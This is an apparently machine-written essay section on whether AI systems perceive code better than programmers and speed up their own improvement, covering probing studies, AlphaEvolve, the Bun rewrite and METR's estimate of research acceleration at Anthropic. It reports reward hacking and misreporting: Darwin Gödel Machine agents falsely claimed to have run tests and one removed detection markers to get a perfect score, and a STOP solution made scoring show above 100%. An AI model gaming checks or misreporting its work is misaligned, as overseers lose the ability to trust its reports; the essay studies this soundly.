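The clearest successes also come from fields with quick, reliable feedback. The rules of Go determine who won, medical records give each patient's sex, and Lean checks whether a proof is valid. No comparable result has come from fields with poor feedback, such as long-term political forecasting, so the claim about "problems of every kind" remains largely untested.

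People missed these regularities for fairly ordinary reasons. Go players trusted tradition, ophthalmologists had no reason to look for signs of a patient's sex, and mathematicians knew only part of the literature. None of this requires understanding that people cannot have. When researchers have seriously tried to teach what a machine found, people have learned at least some of it, as Deutsch's view of people as universal explainers predicts. But there have been few such attempts, and in at least one the researchers deliberately chose ideas that seemed teachable.

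People who learn an idea from a machine may still not use it as well as the machine does. A grandmaster who has understood one of AlphaZero's ideas still can't examine thousands of positions for every move, and an ophthalmologist who knows five signs of a patient's sex may do worse than a network that combines many more.

The long proofs in OpenAI's release, many of them over 100 pages, are the best candidates for something people cannot follow. But hardly anyone has had time to study them, and mathematicians may need years to work out what they contain. Twenty-eight Fields medallists had already warned in September that AI companies' use of open problems as tests might produce answers without understanding. If machines keep producing proofs at this rate, people could fall further behind even though they could understand any single proof.

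## Do machines understand programs better than programmers do?

Yudkowsky expected programming to be the first field in which machines would see more than people do. Large language models now write a lot of code, but they have nothing like the codic modality, the built-in sense for code that he proposed. They process code with the same machinery they use for other text, and they learned to program mainly from code that people wrote.

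A model first splits a program into tokens, which are short strings such as a word, a bracket or part of a name. It turns each token into a long list of numbers, which the model's layers revise one after another. The list for a token at a given layer is called a "hidden state". According to *On the Robustness of LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness* (2026), simple methods can recover facts about a program's grammar and meaning from these states. If a model has a sense for code, nobody designed it, and it is somewhere in these numbers.

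### Looking for a program's state inside a model

Researchers usually test whether a model represents a fact by training a probe, a small program that predicts the fact from the model's hidden states. *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?* (2026) explains that if a very simple probe predicts the fact accurately, that is evidence that the model represents it in an easily accessible form.

Jin and Rinard (2023), in *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs*, trained a small language model from scratch and used probes on it. The model's programs controlled Karel, an imaginary robot that moves around an 8-by-8 grid and picks up or puts down markers. Each of the 500,000 training examples showed five starting grids, the five resulting grids, and a program that turned each starting grid into its result. The model never saw where the robot was between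 commands. By the end of training, it wrote a correct program for 92.4% of new examples.

The probes predicted the robot's position and direction after each command, and whether it was facing an obstacle. Over the second half of training, their accuracy rose together with the model's ability to write correct programs. One kind of probe reached 79%.

A probe can also learn to do the task itself, since the hidden states might contain only a list of the commands so far, which the probe learns to carry out. To check this, Jin and Rinard changed what the commands meant, so that "turn right" moved the robot forward, for example. They then trained a new probe on the old hidden states to find the robot's state under the new meanings. If the hidden states had contained only a list of commands, both probes would have scored equally well, but the new one scored 67%, 12 points lower than the original.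 This is good evidence that the model had learned something about what the commands really do.

The Karel training programs were much simpler than ordinary software, with at most ten commands and no loops or conditions. The evidence from real code is much weaker. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) reports on the use of probes to recover the final value of a variable in short Python programs from four code models. Picking at random from the values already in the prompt would be right about 31% of the time, and none of the probes did clearly better. The researchers therefore couldn't tell whether a model had worked out the value or the probe was picking up what the prompt already showed.

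*From Brewing to Resolution* (2026) points out that a probe, as an outside program, may be able to read an answer from a model's hidden state even when the model's own later layers can't use that answer. A model that kept perfect track of a program would still only be doing what a careful programmer can do with pencil and paper. To support the narrow claim, the model would have to notice things that the programmer misses.

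### Predicting what code will do

A more direct test is to show a model some code and ask what the code will do, without letting the model run it. The four models in the Python study were right 70–75% of the time, well above guessing but far below an ordinary computer, which executes such programs almost perfectly.

Small errors add up when a program has many steps. If a model followed each step correctly 98% of the time, it would have only about an even chance of getting through 35 steps without a mistake. *Learning State-Tracking from Code Using Linear RNNs* (2026) suggests that real code is hard to follow because some of it depends on information the model can't see, such as a random number or a reply from another computer. Models also estimate the result of a loop instead of working through it, even though AI was supposed to do tedious work without getting bored. Training helps more when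 the example programs print their intermediate values, which most real programs don't do.

These results show that present models lack the effortless, reliable view of running code that Yudkowsky hoped for, though a model can often make up for this by running the program and looking at the result. The results don't show that programmers would do better, since people are also bad at tracing long programs in their heads.

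### AlphaEvolve

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, announced in May 2025, depends on running programs. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) describes the process. A person supplies instructions, a starting program, and an evaluator that scores programs automatically. AlphaEvolve picks earlier programs from its database and has language models propose changes to them. It then compiles and scores the new versions and adds the best correct ones to the database. It keeps some variety in the database so that the search doesn't settle too early on one approach.

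The basic idea of AlphaEvolve came from FunSearch, an earlier DeepMind system. Davis (2025) notes in *Some comments on AlphaEvolve* that FunSearch had succeeded on only four mathematical problems, while AlphaEvolve succeeded on thirteen, as well as on matrix multiplication and several practical problems at Google.

The matrix result became the most famous. A matrix is a rectangular grid of numbers, and multiplying two 4-by-4 matrices in the ordinary way takes 64 multiplications. In 1969, the mathematician Volker Strassen found a way to multiply 2-by-2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight. Applying his method twice multiplies 4-by-4 matrices with 7 × 7, or 49, multiplications. AlphaEvolve found a method that needs 48 and works for complex numbers.

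Critics soon pointed to older methods that seemed at least as good. The mathematics blog cp4space (2022) had already mentioned a little-known method by Shmuel Winograd that uses 48 multiplications, and MaplePrimes' *About That 4x4 Matrix Multiplication Result* cites a 1970 method by Abraham Waksman that uses only 46. But both methods require that *ab* always equals *ba*, which is true of ordinary numbers but not of matrices. Saving a multiplication in the 4-by-4 case matters mainly because a huge matrix can be treated as a 4-by-4 grid of smaller matrices, which can then be split up in the same way.

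Two matrices with 4,096 rows and columns can be split six times to reach single numbers, so multiplying them takes 49⁶, or about 13.8 billion, multiplications with Strassen's method and 48⁶, or about 12.2 billion, with AlphaEvolve's. Winograd's and Waksman's methods can't be repeated like this, so AlphaEvolve's result was new, although its practical value is doubtful. According to MaplePrimes, its method initially needs 1,264 additions for a 4-by-4 product, compared with 318 for Strassen's. Including multiplications, the totals are 1,312 and 367 operations.

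People improved on the result the following month, when Dumas and Pernet (2025), in *A non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4×4 matrices using 48 non-complex multiplications*, transformed AlphaEvolve's method into one that needs only fractions rather than complex numbers. It is still unknown whether 47 multiplications are enough for complex matrices, and Epoch AI's *The Rank of the 4×4 Matrix-Multiplication Tensor* poses this question as a challenge for AI.

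AlphaEvolve's work on Google's own software was less elegant but more useful. According to Google Cloud, it found a better rule for assigning jobs to machines, which recovers an average of 0.7% of the company's computing capacity. Google DeepMind (2025) says that AlphaEvolve also made an important routine in the training of its Gemini models 23% faster, which cut total training time by 1%. If the routine ran 1.23 times as fast, its running time fell by about 19%, so it must have originally taken up only about a twentieth of training time. These are Google's own figures, but the scheduling rule went into real use. Among the comparable scheduling systems that *Large Language Models for AI Infrastructure* (2026) surveys, only AlphaEvolve has a reported production deployment.

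### How much of this is insight?

AlphaEvolve's language models had to propose code changes worth testing. When EURISKO changed its own control code almost at random, every change caused a bug. A language model's changes are far more likely to leave the program working, so the model must have learned a good deal about how the parts of a program work together.

For the Gemini routine, AlphaEvolve had to find a way to divide large matrices into pieces, and the best division depends heavily on the hardware. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) reports that AlphaEvolve was given no details of the hardware. It tried different divisions, and the evaluator measured how long each took. This resembles Michael Wiik's suggestion that the watchmakers could perfect a coffee maker by changing it and watching how people reacted. AlphaEvolve's divisions were better than those of human experts, but it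 could find them without knowing why they worked.

A self-improving system can succeed even if most of its ideas are bad. Suppose one proposed change in a thousand is an improvement. A programmer who tests 20 changes a day will find one improvement every 50 days on average, while a system that tests 10,000 a day will find ten a day. To match that rate, the programmer's changes would have to be 500 times as likely to be improvements.

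Two other findings suggest that much of AlphaEvolve's success comes from outside the model. The open system in *CodeEvolve* (2025) equalled or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine benchmarks, and performed well with freely available models. If other models can do this inside a similar search, the results don't depend on one model's exceptional insight. People also do much of the thinking in advance. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) found that experts using AlphaEvolve spent many months working out which constraints and rewards would lead it to valid solutions.

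### From 3 times faster to 52

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, compares how much models and people can speed up code. Anthropic gives each model it releases code that trains a small AI system and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible. The new version has to pass the same correctness checks as the old one. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast on average in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. Anthropic says a skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

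A program that runs 52 times as fast takes less than 2% of the original time, so the model must have shortened or removed every part that originally took longer than that. This looks like broad skill, but it also means the starting code was very wasteful. Anthropic itself warns that the multiple depends on how much room for improvement the code leaves, and shouldn't be read as a speed-up of real training.

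The human figure is for reaching a 4-fold gain, so it doesn't show how far a researcher could get with a week and unlimited attempts. Anthropic ran the test itself, and this account includes no outside replication. Even so, the difference between 4 and 52 is large, and Mythos Preview is probably better than most programmers at this job. The job is also well suited to trial and error, since the model can change the code, time it and try again.

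Finding faults is closer to what Yudkowsky had in mind. Anthropic now has Claude review every proposed change to its software. The company found that this reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past failures of claude.ai, all of which its engineers had missed. Anthropic also says Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 serious security flaws in important software within weeks.

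These are regularities in code that programmers had overlooked, so they support the narrow claim more than the speed test does. But a reviewer that raises many false alarms would be less useful than the one-third figure suggests. Some of the models' success must also come from effort, because no company could afford to have expert programmers search every line of the world's important software for as long as the models can.

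### Half a million lines in eleven days

The rewriting of Bun, which runs JavaScript programs, shows how much effort alone can do. Bun had 535,496 lines of code in Zig, a language in which programmers must manage memory themselves, and mistakes in doing so had caused many crashes. In May 2026, its creator, Jarred Sumner, used an early version of Claude Fable 5 to translate it into Rust, a language that prevents many such mistakes. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) says that this took 11 days and would have taken three engineers about a year. Anthropic had bought Bun the previous December, so this is also a company's account of its own product. But Willison (2026) found traces of the Rust version inside Anthropic's Claude Code, which suggests that it is in everyday use on many computers.

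Sumner spent about three hours with Claude working out how to express Zig's patterns in Rust, tried the method on three files, and then applied it to all 1,448. One copy of Claude translated each file and two others looked for mistakes. The first draft took about two days, according to The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, and none of it compiled. Claude then fixed roughly 1,600 compiler errors and kept going until the program passed Bun's existing tests, which make over a million checks.

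About 64 copies of Claude worked at once. If all of them ran for the full 11 days, they used nearly 17,000 hours, compared with 6,000 for three engineers working 2,000 hours each. By Sumner's estimate, then, each copy got less done per hour than an engineer would have. The project was fast because there were so many copies and they didn't sleep. It was fairly cheap, at about $165,000.

The new version had 19 known regressions, things that used to work and no longer did. Most came from code that looks the same in Zig and Rust but means something different. In Zig, for example, an instruction placed inside a check called "assert" always runs. Rust has a similar check that is removed from the finished product, along with any instruction inside it. Claude put a necessary step inside one of these Rust checks, so the program worked for its developers but failed for some users.

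Yudkowsky wanted an AI to recognise the same algorithm in two programs that look different, but here Claude treated two pieces of code as the same because they looked alike. Nineteen such failures in half a million lines is impressively few, and the reviewing copies of Claude did catch some subtle errors, including one that would have released the same memory twice. But the mistakes are typical of a reader who judges code by how it looks, and a working sense of what code does should have prevented most of them.

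### More code, fewer human reviewers

Ordinary companies have gained less. In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) studied a software company whose head of technology told its engineers in June 2025 to double their output with AI. They measured output in pull requests, the sets of changes that programmers submit for others to check. The monthly average per active developer rose from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, a factor of 2.09. After allowing for changes that affected everyone at the company, the researchers estimated that AI had multiplied output by about 1.46.

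People remained responsible for checking the work, but they did less of the checking. The share of pull requests that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an automated AI review rose from about 19% to 84%. The share that drew a comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%. The typical reviewer commented on about as many pull requests as before but approved roughly twice as many without comment. The study found no sudden fall in quality, although its measures would miss many kinds of defect.

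AI-written code may also need more checking. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites a study of 278,790 review conversations, in which people went through 11.8% more rounds of review for AI-generated code than for human code. If models predicted the consequences of their changes better than programmers do, reviewers might need fewer rounds.

The gains at the company He and colleagues studied were also uneven. Developers who adopted AI produced about 44% more pull requests in code collections started since 2022, but only 12% more in older ones, and the 12% gain could be due to chance. A superior sense for structure ought to help most with old code that few people remember. But the newer collections also used more modern languages and tools, so age may not be the reason for the difference.

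### The 2002 prediction

In *Levels of Organization*, Yudkowsky suggested that a fairly primitive mind with a sense for code might program better than people. Current models are better than most programmers at some parts of the job, especially making code faster and searching it for security flaws, but not at every part. Anthropic says that large gaps remain in Claude's judgement about which goals to pursue, in engineering as well as research. Hal Finney and the Foresight Institute thought that a special sense for code would not provide the ability to choose what a program should do.

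The models that program well also write essays and prove theorems, and they learned to do all of this by much the same method, so their skill at code did not appear in an otherwise primitive system. Programming is among their strongest abilities, perhaps because code is plentiful and easy to test. If so, models are good at programming for the same reason they are good at Go and formal mathematics, and would be even without any special affinity for code.

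Nobody built the codic modality, so nobody knows whether it would have worked as Yudkowsky hoped. Machines learned to program at a high level without it. Matt Gingell's "burbling infant", which would learn its own representations from raw data, was a better guess about how they would do so. The Karel experiment shows that such a learner can learn some of what code means.

It is still unclear how well the largest models perceive structure in programs, because nearly all their best results also involve speed, repetition and automatic tests. To separate perception from these other factors, researchers could give programmers and models the same unfamiliar code and the same short time, with no way to run it, and ask both to find the faults. If the models did clearly better, that would be much stronger evidence for the narrow claim than another speed record.

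## Do AI systems now speed up their own improvement?

The bootstrapping claim is true only if a system can improve itself in ways that make it better at finding further improvements. Researchers have tested this on small programs that rewrite the code around a language model, where they can observe the whole process. At AI companies, today's models help people train their successors. Evidence from this much larger process is more important but much harder to interpret.

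### An improver that rewrites itself

In *Self-Taught Optimizer* (2023), Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues started with a short program they called a "seed improver". The seed improver takes another program and a way of scoring it, prompts a language model for several better versions, and returns the one with the highest score. Since the improver is also a program, the researchers could run it on itself, scoring it by how well it improved solutions to a separate problem.

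In that problem, each string of 0s and 1s has a label marking whether certain secretly chosen positions contain an odd number of 1s, but some of the labels are wrong. The solver has to work out which positions were chosen.

Over a few rounds of rewriting itself, the improver got better on average with GPT-4 but worse with two weaker models, GPT-3.5 and Mixtral. This dependence on the model fits Yudkowsky's 2002 warning against relying on an unintelligent core. The improved program also did better than the original on problems not used in its rewriting. On one kind of logic puzzle, it scored about 75%, compared with 21% for the original.

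GPT-4 mostly proposed search methods that computer scientists already knew, such as genetic algorithms, which combine and vary the best candidates so far. GPT-4 itself never changed, so the loop could only find better ways of using it. Zelikman and colleagues therefore said this was not full recursive self-improvement. They also found a solution that returned its answers in an unexpected shape, which made the scoring code report an accuracy above 100%.

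### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) applied the idea to a more capable program in *Darwin Gödel Machine*. Schmidhuber's Gödel machine had to prove that a rewrite would help, but this one tries the rewrite and measures the result. It began as a simple coding agent, a language model with one tool for running commands and another for editing files. In each round, an agent looks at records of its failures, chooses a feature to add, and changes its own code. The system then runs the new version on a set of programming tests. An archive keeps every version that still works, and later rounds can start from any of them.

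After 80 rounds, the best version solved 50% of the tasks the researchers used from SWE-bench, a collection of real software problems. The starting version had solved 20%. On another benchmark, Polyglot, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. Many of the improvements were fairly ordinary, such as viewing part of a file instead of all of it, or making several attempts at a problem and choosing the best.

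To measure how much self-improvement mattered, the researchers also ran a version in which the original agent made all the changes. It reached about 39% on SWE-bench. So a fixed improver could explain 19 of the 30 percentage points that the self-improving version gained, and the other 11 apparently came from the improver getting better. This is unusually direct evidence of strong self-improvement, although each run took about two weeks and a difference of this size could partly be luck.

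Without the archive, each round had to build on the latest version, and the score reached only about 23%. A mediocre version may have excellent descendants, and a change that looks good now can lead to versions that stop improving. *Huxley-Gödel Machine* (Wang, Piękos and colleagues, 2025) studied this mismatch and chose which agents to modify by how well their descendants performed. This measure suits the bootstrapping claim better than an agent's own score does, because a self-improving system needs gains that lead to further gains.

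Programming is a favourable case for self-improvement because an agent that becomes better at coding also becomes better at changing its own code. Getting better at a task such as reviewing scientific papers doesn't have this effect. *Hyperagents* (2026), a successor to the Darwin Gödel Machine, tries to solve this problem by also letting the system edit its procedure for choosing changes to itself. But the language model stays the same here too, so the system can't redesign the component that handles most of its reasoning.

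The Darwin Gödel Machine's agents also sometimes falsely reported that they had run tests. The researchers asked the system to fix this, and used special markers in the agents' records to detect false reports. One version got a perfect score by removing the markers. EURISKO had a similar problem when a rule kept adding its own name to other rules' discoveries. A person reading the code could spot both tricks, but a system that relied only on the score would have counted each as a success.

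### METR's estimate for Anthropic

An AI company can improve the language model itself, which none of these small programs could do. From August 12 to October 29, 2026, staff from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, studied how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. METR published the results on November 5 as *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people and included around fifteen interviews.

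METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models at about twice its rate between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3. The conclusion covers only well-specified tasks, whose goals are clear enough for a program or another model to grade the result.

The main public evidence is an index that combines many benchmark results into one number. On Anthropic's version, called AECI, scores since October 2025 have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. If an index point represents the same amount of progress throughout, Anthropic made roughly two years of progress in one. But the answer depends on the scale, as it did with the ratio *r* in the 1998 model.

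The estimate also depends on the method of analysis. Bot Mutiny reports that other reasonable choices gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR offered two possible explanations for why 1.4 is lower than 1.9. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise and make 1.9 too high. Alternatively, its models may be less specialised for benchmarks than its competitors' models, which would make 1.4 too low.

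Much of the acceleration appears in models that nobody outside Anthropic can test. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, the report covers three recent unreleased models, whose training finished between July and October. Anthropic's earlier system card for Claude Haiku 5.5 put the acceleration at 1.7. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR got a higher figure because it included newer models.

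The public can't check the rest of the case either. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the report, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said in a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that the details were commercially sensitive and could show competitors how to speed up. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions and said Anthropic planned to publish its own analysis in the coming weeks.

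METR took no payment for the study, though Anthropic provided free access to its models. One team member had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. METR is therefore more independent than Anthropic's own researchers, but readers still have to trust its judgement about evidence they can't see.

### How much of the speed-up comes from AI?

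METR guessed, with a lot of uncertainty, that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration in October 2026. If this means 80% of the increase in the rate from 1 to 1.9, AI added about 0.7 and other causes about 0.2. METR was confident that the other causes did not include faster growth in training compute, the computing power used to train models. That leaves better methods, better data and better use of the hardware, any of which people might have found without AI.

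Anthropic's employees gave much higher estimates of how much AI helped them. In informal polls, users of the company's most capable internal model estimated, on average, that it made them about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, double their figure for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. According to Infobae, METR considered these answers very weak evidence because employees put little effort into them and because making individual employees more productive does not speed up the whole company by the same factor.

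Suppose that research needs both people and experiments, and that its pace rises with the square root of researchers' productivity. If every researcher became 12 times as productive, research would go about 3.5 times as fast. To double the pace, each researcher would need to be 4 times as productive. The square root is an assumption, but the example shows how an employee's estimate can be much higher than the company's speed-up without either figure being wrong.

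Anthropic reported a fourfold productivity gain from an earlier model. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* argued that, taken literally, this would make AI as useful as having employees do everything four times as fast, including meetings and thinking, and judged that very unlikely.

Another estimate starts from the amount of code. Anthropic reported that its engineers were merging 8 times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in earlier years, but warned that this almost certainly overstated the gain in productivity. Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher, estimated what the figure implied about researchers' total output (Kwa 2026). He assumed that each line was as useful as before, and all of his economic models implied that output had more than doubled. Some of his colleagues disagreed. If AI writes longer programs to do the same job,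 the assumption fails and the true gain is smaller.

### A late arrival of reasoning models?

The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist has suggested a different explanation for Anthropic's acceleration. In the thread *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024), nostalgebraist points out that OpenAI's models also began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models. These models learn to work through a problem at length before answering, through reinforcement learning, a training method that rewards successful attempts. Coding agents were too weak at the time for anyone to credit them with the change.

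Anthropic's models showed no such jump in 2024 but did in late 2025. Each of the two companies had one jump followed by roughly steady progress, so the industry as a whole did not speed up twice and end at four times its original pace. Anthropic may therefore have benefited from the same training method a year later, and AI assistance may have contributed less than METR thinks.

METR partly agrees with nostalgebraist, saying that causes other than AI probably played a large role in late 2025. It disagrees about the present, and it had access to internal evidence that nostalgebraist did not. But nostalgebraist's argument is still serious, because public scores show the timing of the jump and the comparison with OpenAI requires no confidential data.

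Future data should help distinguish the explanations. If the new training method caused most of the jump, Anthropic's progress should stay at about twice the old rate or slow down as the method runs out of easy gains. If AI assistance caused it, progress should keep accelerating as the assistants improve. OpenAI is a useful comparison because its earlier jump is already in its figures. A second jump there, while its researchers were relying heavily on coding agents, would support METR's explanation.

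Ramez Naam makes a related criticism in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, arguing that benchmarks greatly exaggerate the length of real research tasks AI can complete. His evidence comes from inside OpenAI and Google. The length of tasks OpenAI's systems could complete at an 80% success rate grew much more slowly from June to October than popular forecasts implied. Naam uses little Anthropic data because the company hasn't published comparable figures, so he does not directly contradict METR.

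Still, his argument matters for the feedback loop, because research involves many tasks that are hard to specify, such as deciding which result is worth pursuing. If models are improving mainly at tasks with clear answers, their rising scores will overstate how much more they can contribute to the next model. METR acknowledged this possibility. According to *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, uncutnews.ch's German reprint of the report, METR also listed reasons its estimate might be too low, including signs that some growth rates had recently risen further.

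### Faster progress and self-sustaining progress

AI could double the pace of research without making the process self-sustaining. Suppose AI lets a company make two years of progress, at its old rate, in one year. If the help never gets any better, the company would make six years of progress over the next three years. If the pace instead doubled again each year, it would make 4 + 8 + 16, or 28, years of progress. The first year is the same in both cases, so that year's progress alone can't show which case the company is in.

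Forethought, a research organisation, tried to estimate which course AI research would take if AI did all of it. In *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?* (2025), Davidson and Houlden consider how many times the efficiency of AI software doubles when the total research effort put into it doubles. Their central estimate is 1.2, and they thought the figure was probably between 0.4 and 3.6. If it is above 1, progress can accelerate without more hardware, because better software amounts to more AI researchers, who improve the software again.

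In the simplest version of this model, a figure of 1.2 means that each doubling takes about 11% less time than the one before. If the first took six months, ten doublings would take a little over three years, compared with five years at a constant pace. At 0.4, each doubling would take nearly three times as long as the last, so progress would continue but soon become very slow. The plausible range includes both figures, so this estimate supports the possibility of a self-sustaining loop but doesn't show that one is likely.

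The simple model also leaves out two delays. Researchers need computing power to test their ideas, and a million AI researchers sharing one cluster would still have to wait to use it. Training a new model also often takes months, and the model can't contribute to research until its training is at least partly finished. Forethought argued that these bottlenecks would probably slow an acceleration without preventing it. Nobody has yet tested this with AI doing most of the research.

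METR looked for bottlenecks at Anthropic and found no evidence that a shortage of computing power, data or new ideas would prevent further progress over the next 12 months. But the team changed its mind several times as it learned more, and said it was not confident. thezvi notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic removed the analysis of the bottlenecks from the public version. This omission is unfortunate because bottlenecks largely determine whether a speed-up will continue.

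Several more cautious judgements came before METR's report. Cunningham and colleagues concluded in September 2026 that the feedback was still too weak to sustain itself. METR's findings are compatible with this, because feedback can double the pace of progress and still be too weak to keep accelerating it. But they count against some forecasts of the speed-up. According to thezvi, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected AI to multiply the pace of progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026.

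Anthropic's own public estimate also looks low. In a document published in August, it said that AI had made its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast (Benzinga, 2026). The private version gave a central estimate of just below a 2x speedup, according to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, and METR calculated 1.97x from one of its indicators. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR said that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

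The difference between 1.97 and 2 is trivial as a measurement, but Anthropic's safety policy uses acceleration as a warning sign. In a companion report, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR found it plausible that models from July had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold, although it agreed that the risk of catastrophe from them was low. METR (2026) had also objected to an earlier risk report, saying in May that Anthropic had not adequately supported its February conclusions about automated research, partly because a staff survey was too small and its questions too crude.

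### Who is doing the research?

Anthropic also measures how much of its research AI does. Its R&D Automation Index, published in September, divides work into levels according to how much of it Claude handles. The share of work that Claude "leads", with people supervising, rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. Anthropic's own models made these ratings, so the index could be wrong if the models misjudged who did what.

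A larger share of the work does not translate directly into a faster pace. If Claude did 26% of the work instantly and people did the rest at their old speed, the company would be only about 1.35 times as fast. Reaching 1.9 times would require Claude to do about 47% instantly. Claude also helps people with the work they still lead, which may account for much of the remaining speed-up.

thezvi quotes an extrapolation by the writer Benjamin Todd, in which Claude leads Anthropic's internal research by mid-2027 and may be close to automating all of it by the end of that year. A share that rises from almost nothing to a quarter in six months is certainly growing quickly. But a company will naturally automate the easiest work first, and the last quarter may be much harder than the first.

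*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis and colleagues, July 2026) suggests that AI agents may complete every step of a research project without producing good research. The study gave agents questions from two unpublished research papers. Agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. A check on one of the papers with a different model, GPT-5.6 Sol, gave similar results. The study covered only two papers, and Anthropic has since trained stronger models.

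METR found a similar division at Anthropic. Bot Mutiny reports that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training a model. Most of the acceleration came from AI assisting human researchers. But some of these researchers had seen "signs of life" suggesting that such contributions could come soon.

This puts Anthropic at about the third of Yudkowsky's 2002 stages, in which the AI does a significant share of the work but people supply almost all the creativity. It would reach the fourth and last stage if its models began to make major discoveries about training that were as original as its researchers' own, but less frequent or not as good.

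The comparison has limits, because Yudkowsky was describing one program that rewrites itself, while Claude helps people train a different model. When Claude finds a better training method, only a successor trained with it benefits. The successor has to learn its skills again from data, which can include material that an earlier model produced. This makes each cycle slower than editing a running program, and lets people test the new model before it helps train the next one.

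Claude can help train a successor without understanding itself, so the current loop of AI systems helping to build their successors could become self-sustaining even if nobody has built a seed AI in the original sense.

### Improving together

Some researchers prefer to keep people in this loop. In *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence* (2025), Jason Weston and Jakob Foerster propose that developers aim for AI that is good at doing research with people, from choosing problems to interpreting experiments. People would learn from the collaboration while improving the models.

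Weston and Foerster think that this would be faster as well as safer, because people and models currently have different strengths and a team can use both. METR's findings give some support to the claim about speed, since most of the speed-up it attributes to AI came from AI assisting people. Working together would also give people a better chance of noticing when a system has improved its score without improving its work. The agent that removed the markers from its records, for example, would have counted as a success by its score alone.

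The proposal depends on people having something useful to add. If models eventually did better research alone, a company that required human participation would fall behind one that didn't, and it would be tempted to keep people involved in name only. Programmers who approve AI-written code without comment may already be moving toward that. Weston and Foerster want developers to build benchmarks for collaboration and train models on them, as developers already do for coding. That could keep the partnership useful for longer, but companies would still face commercial pressure to abandon it.
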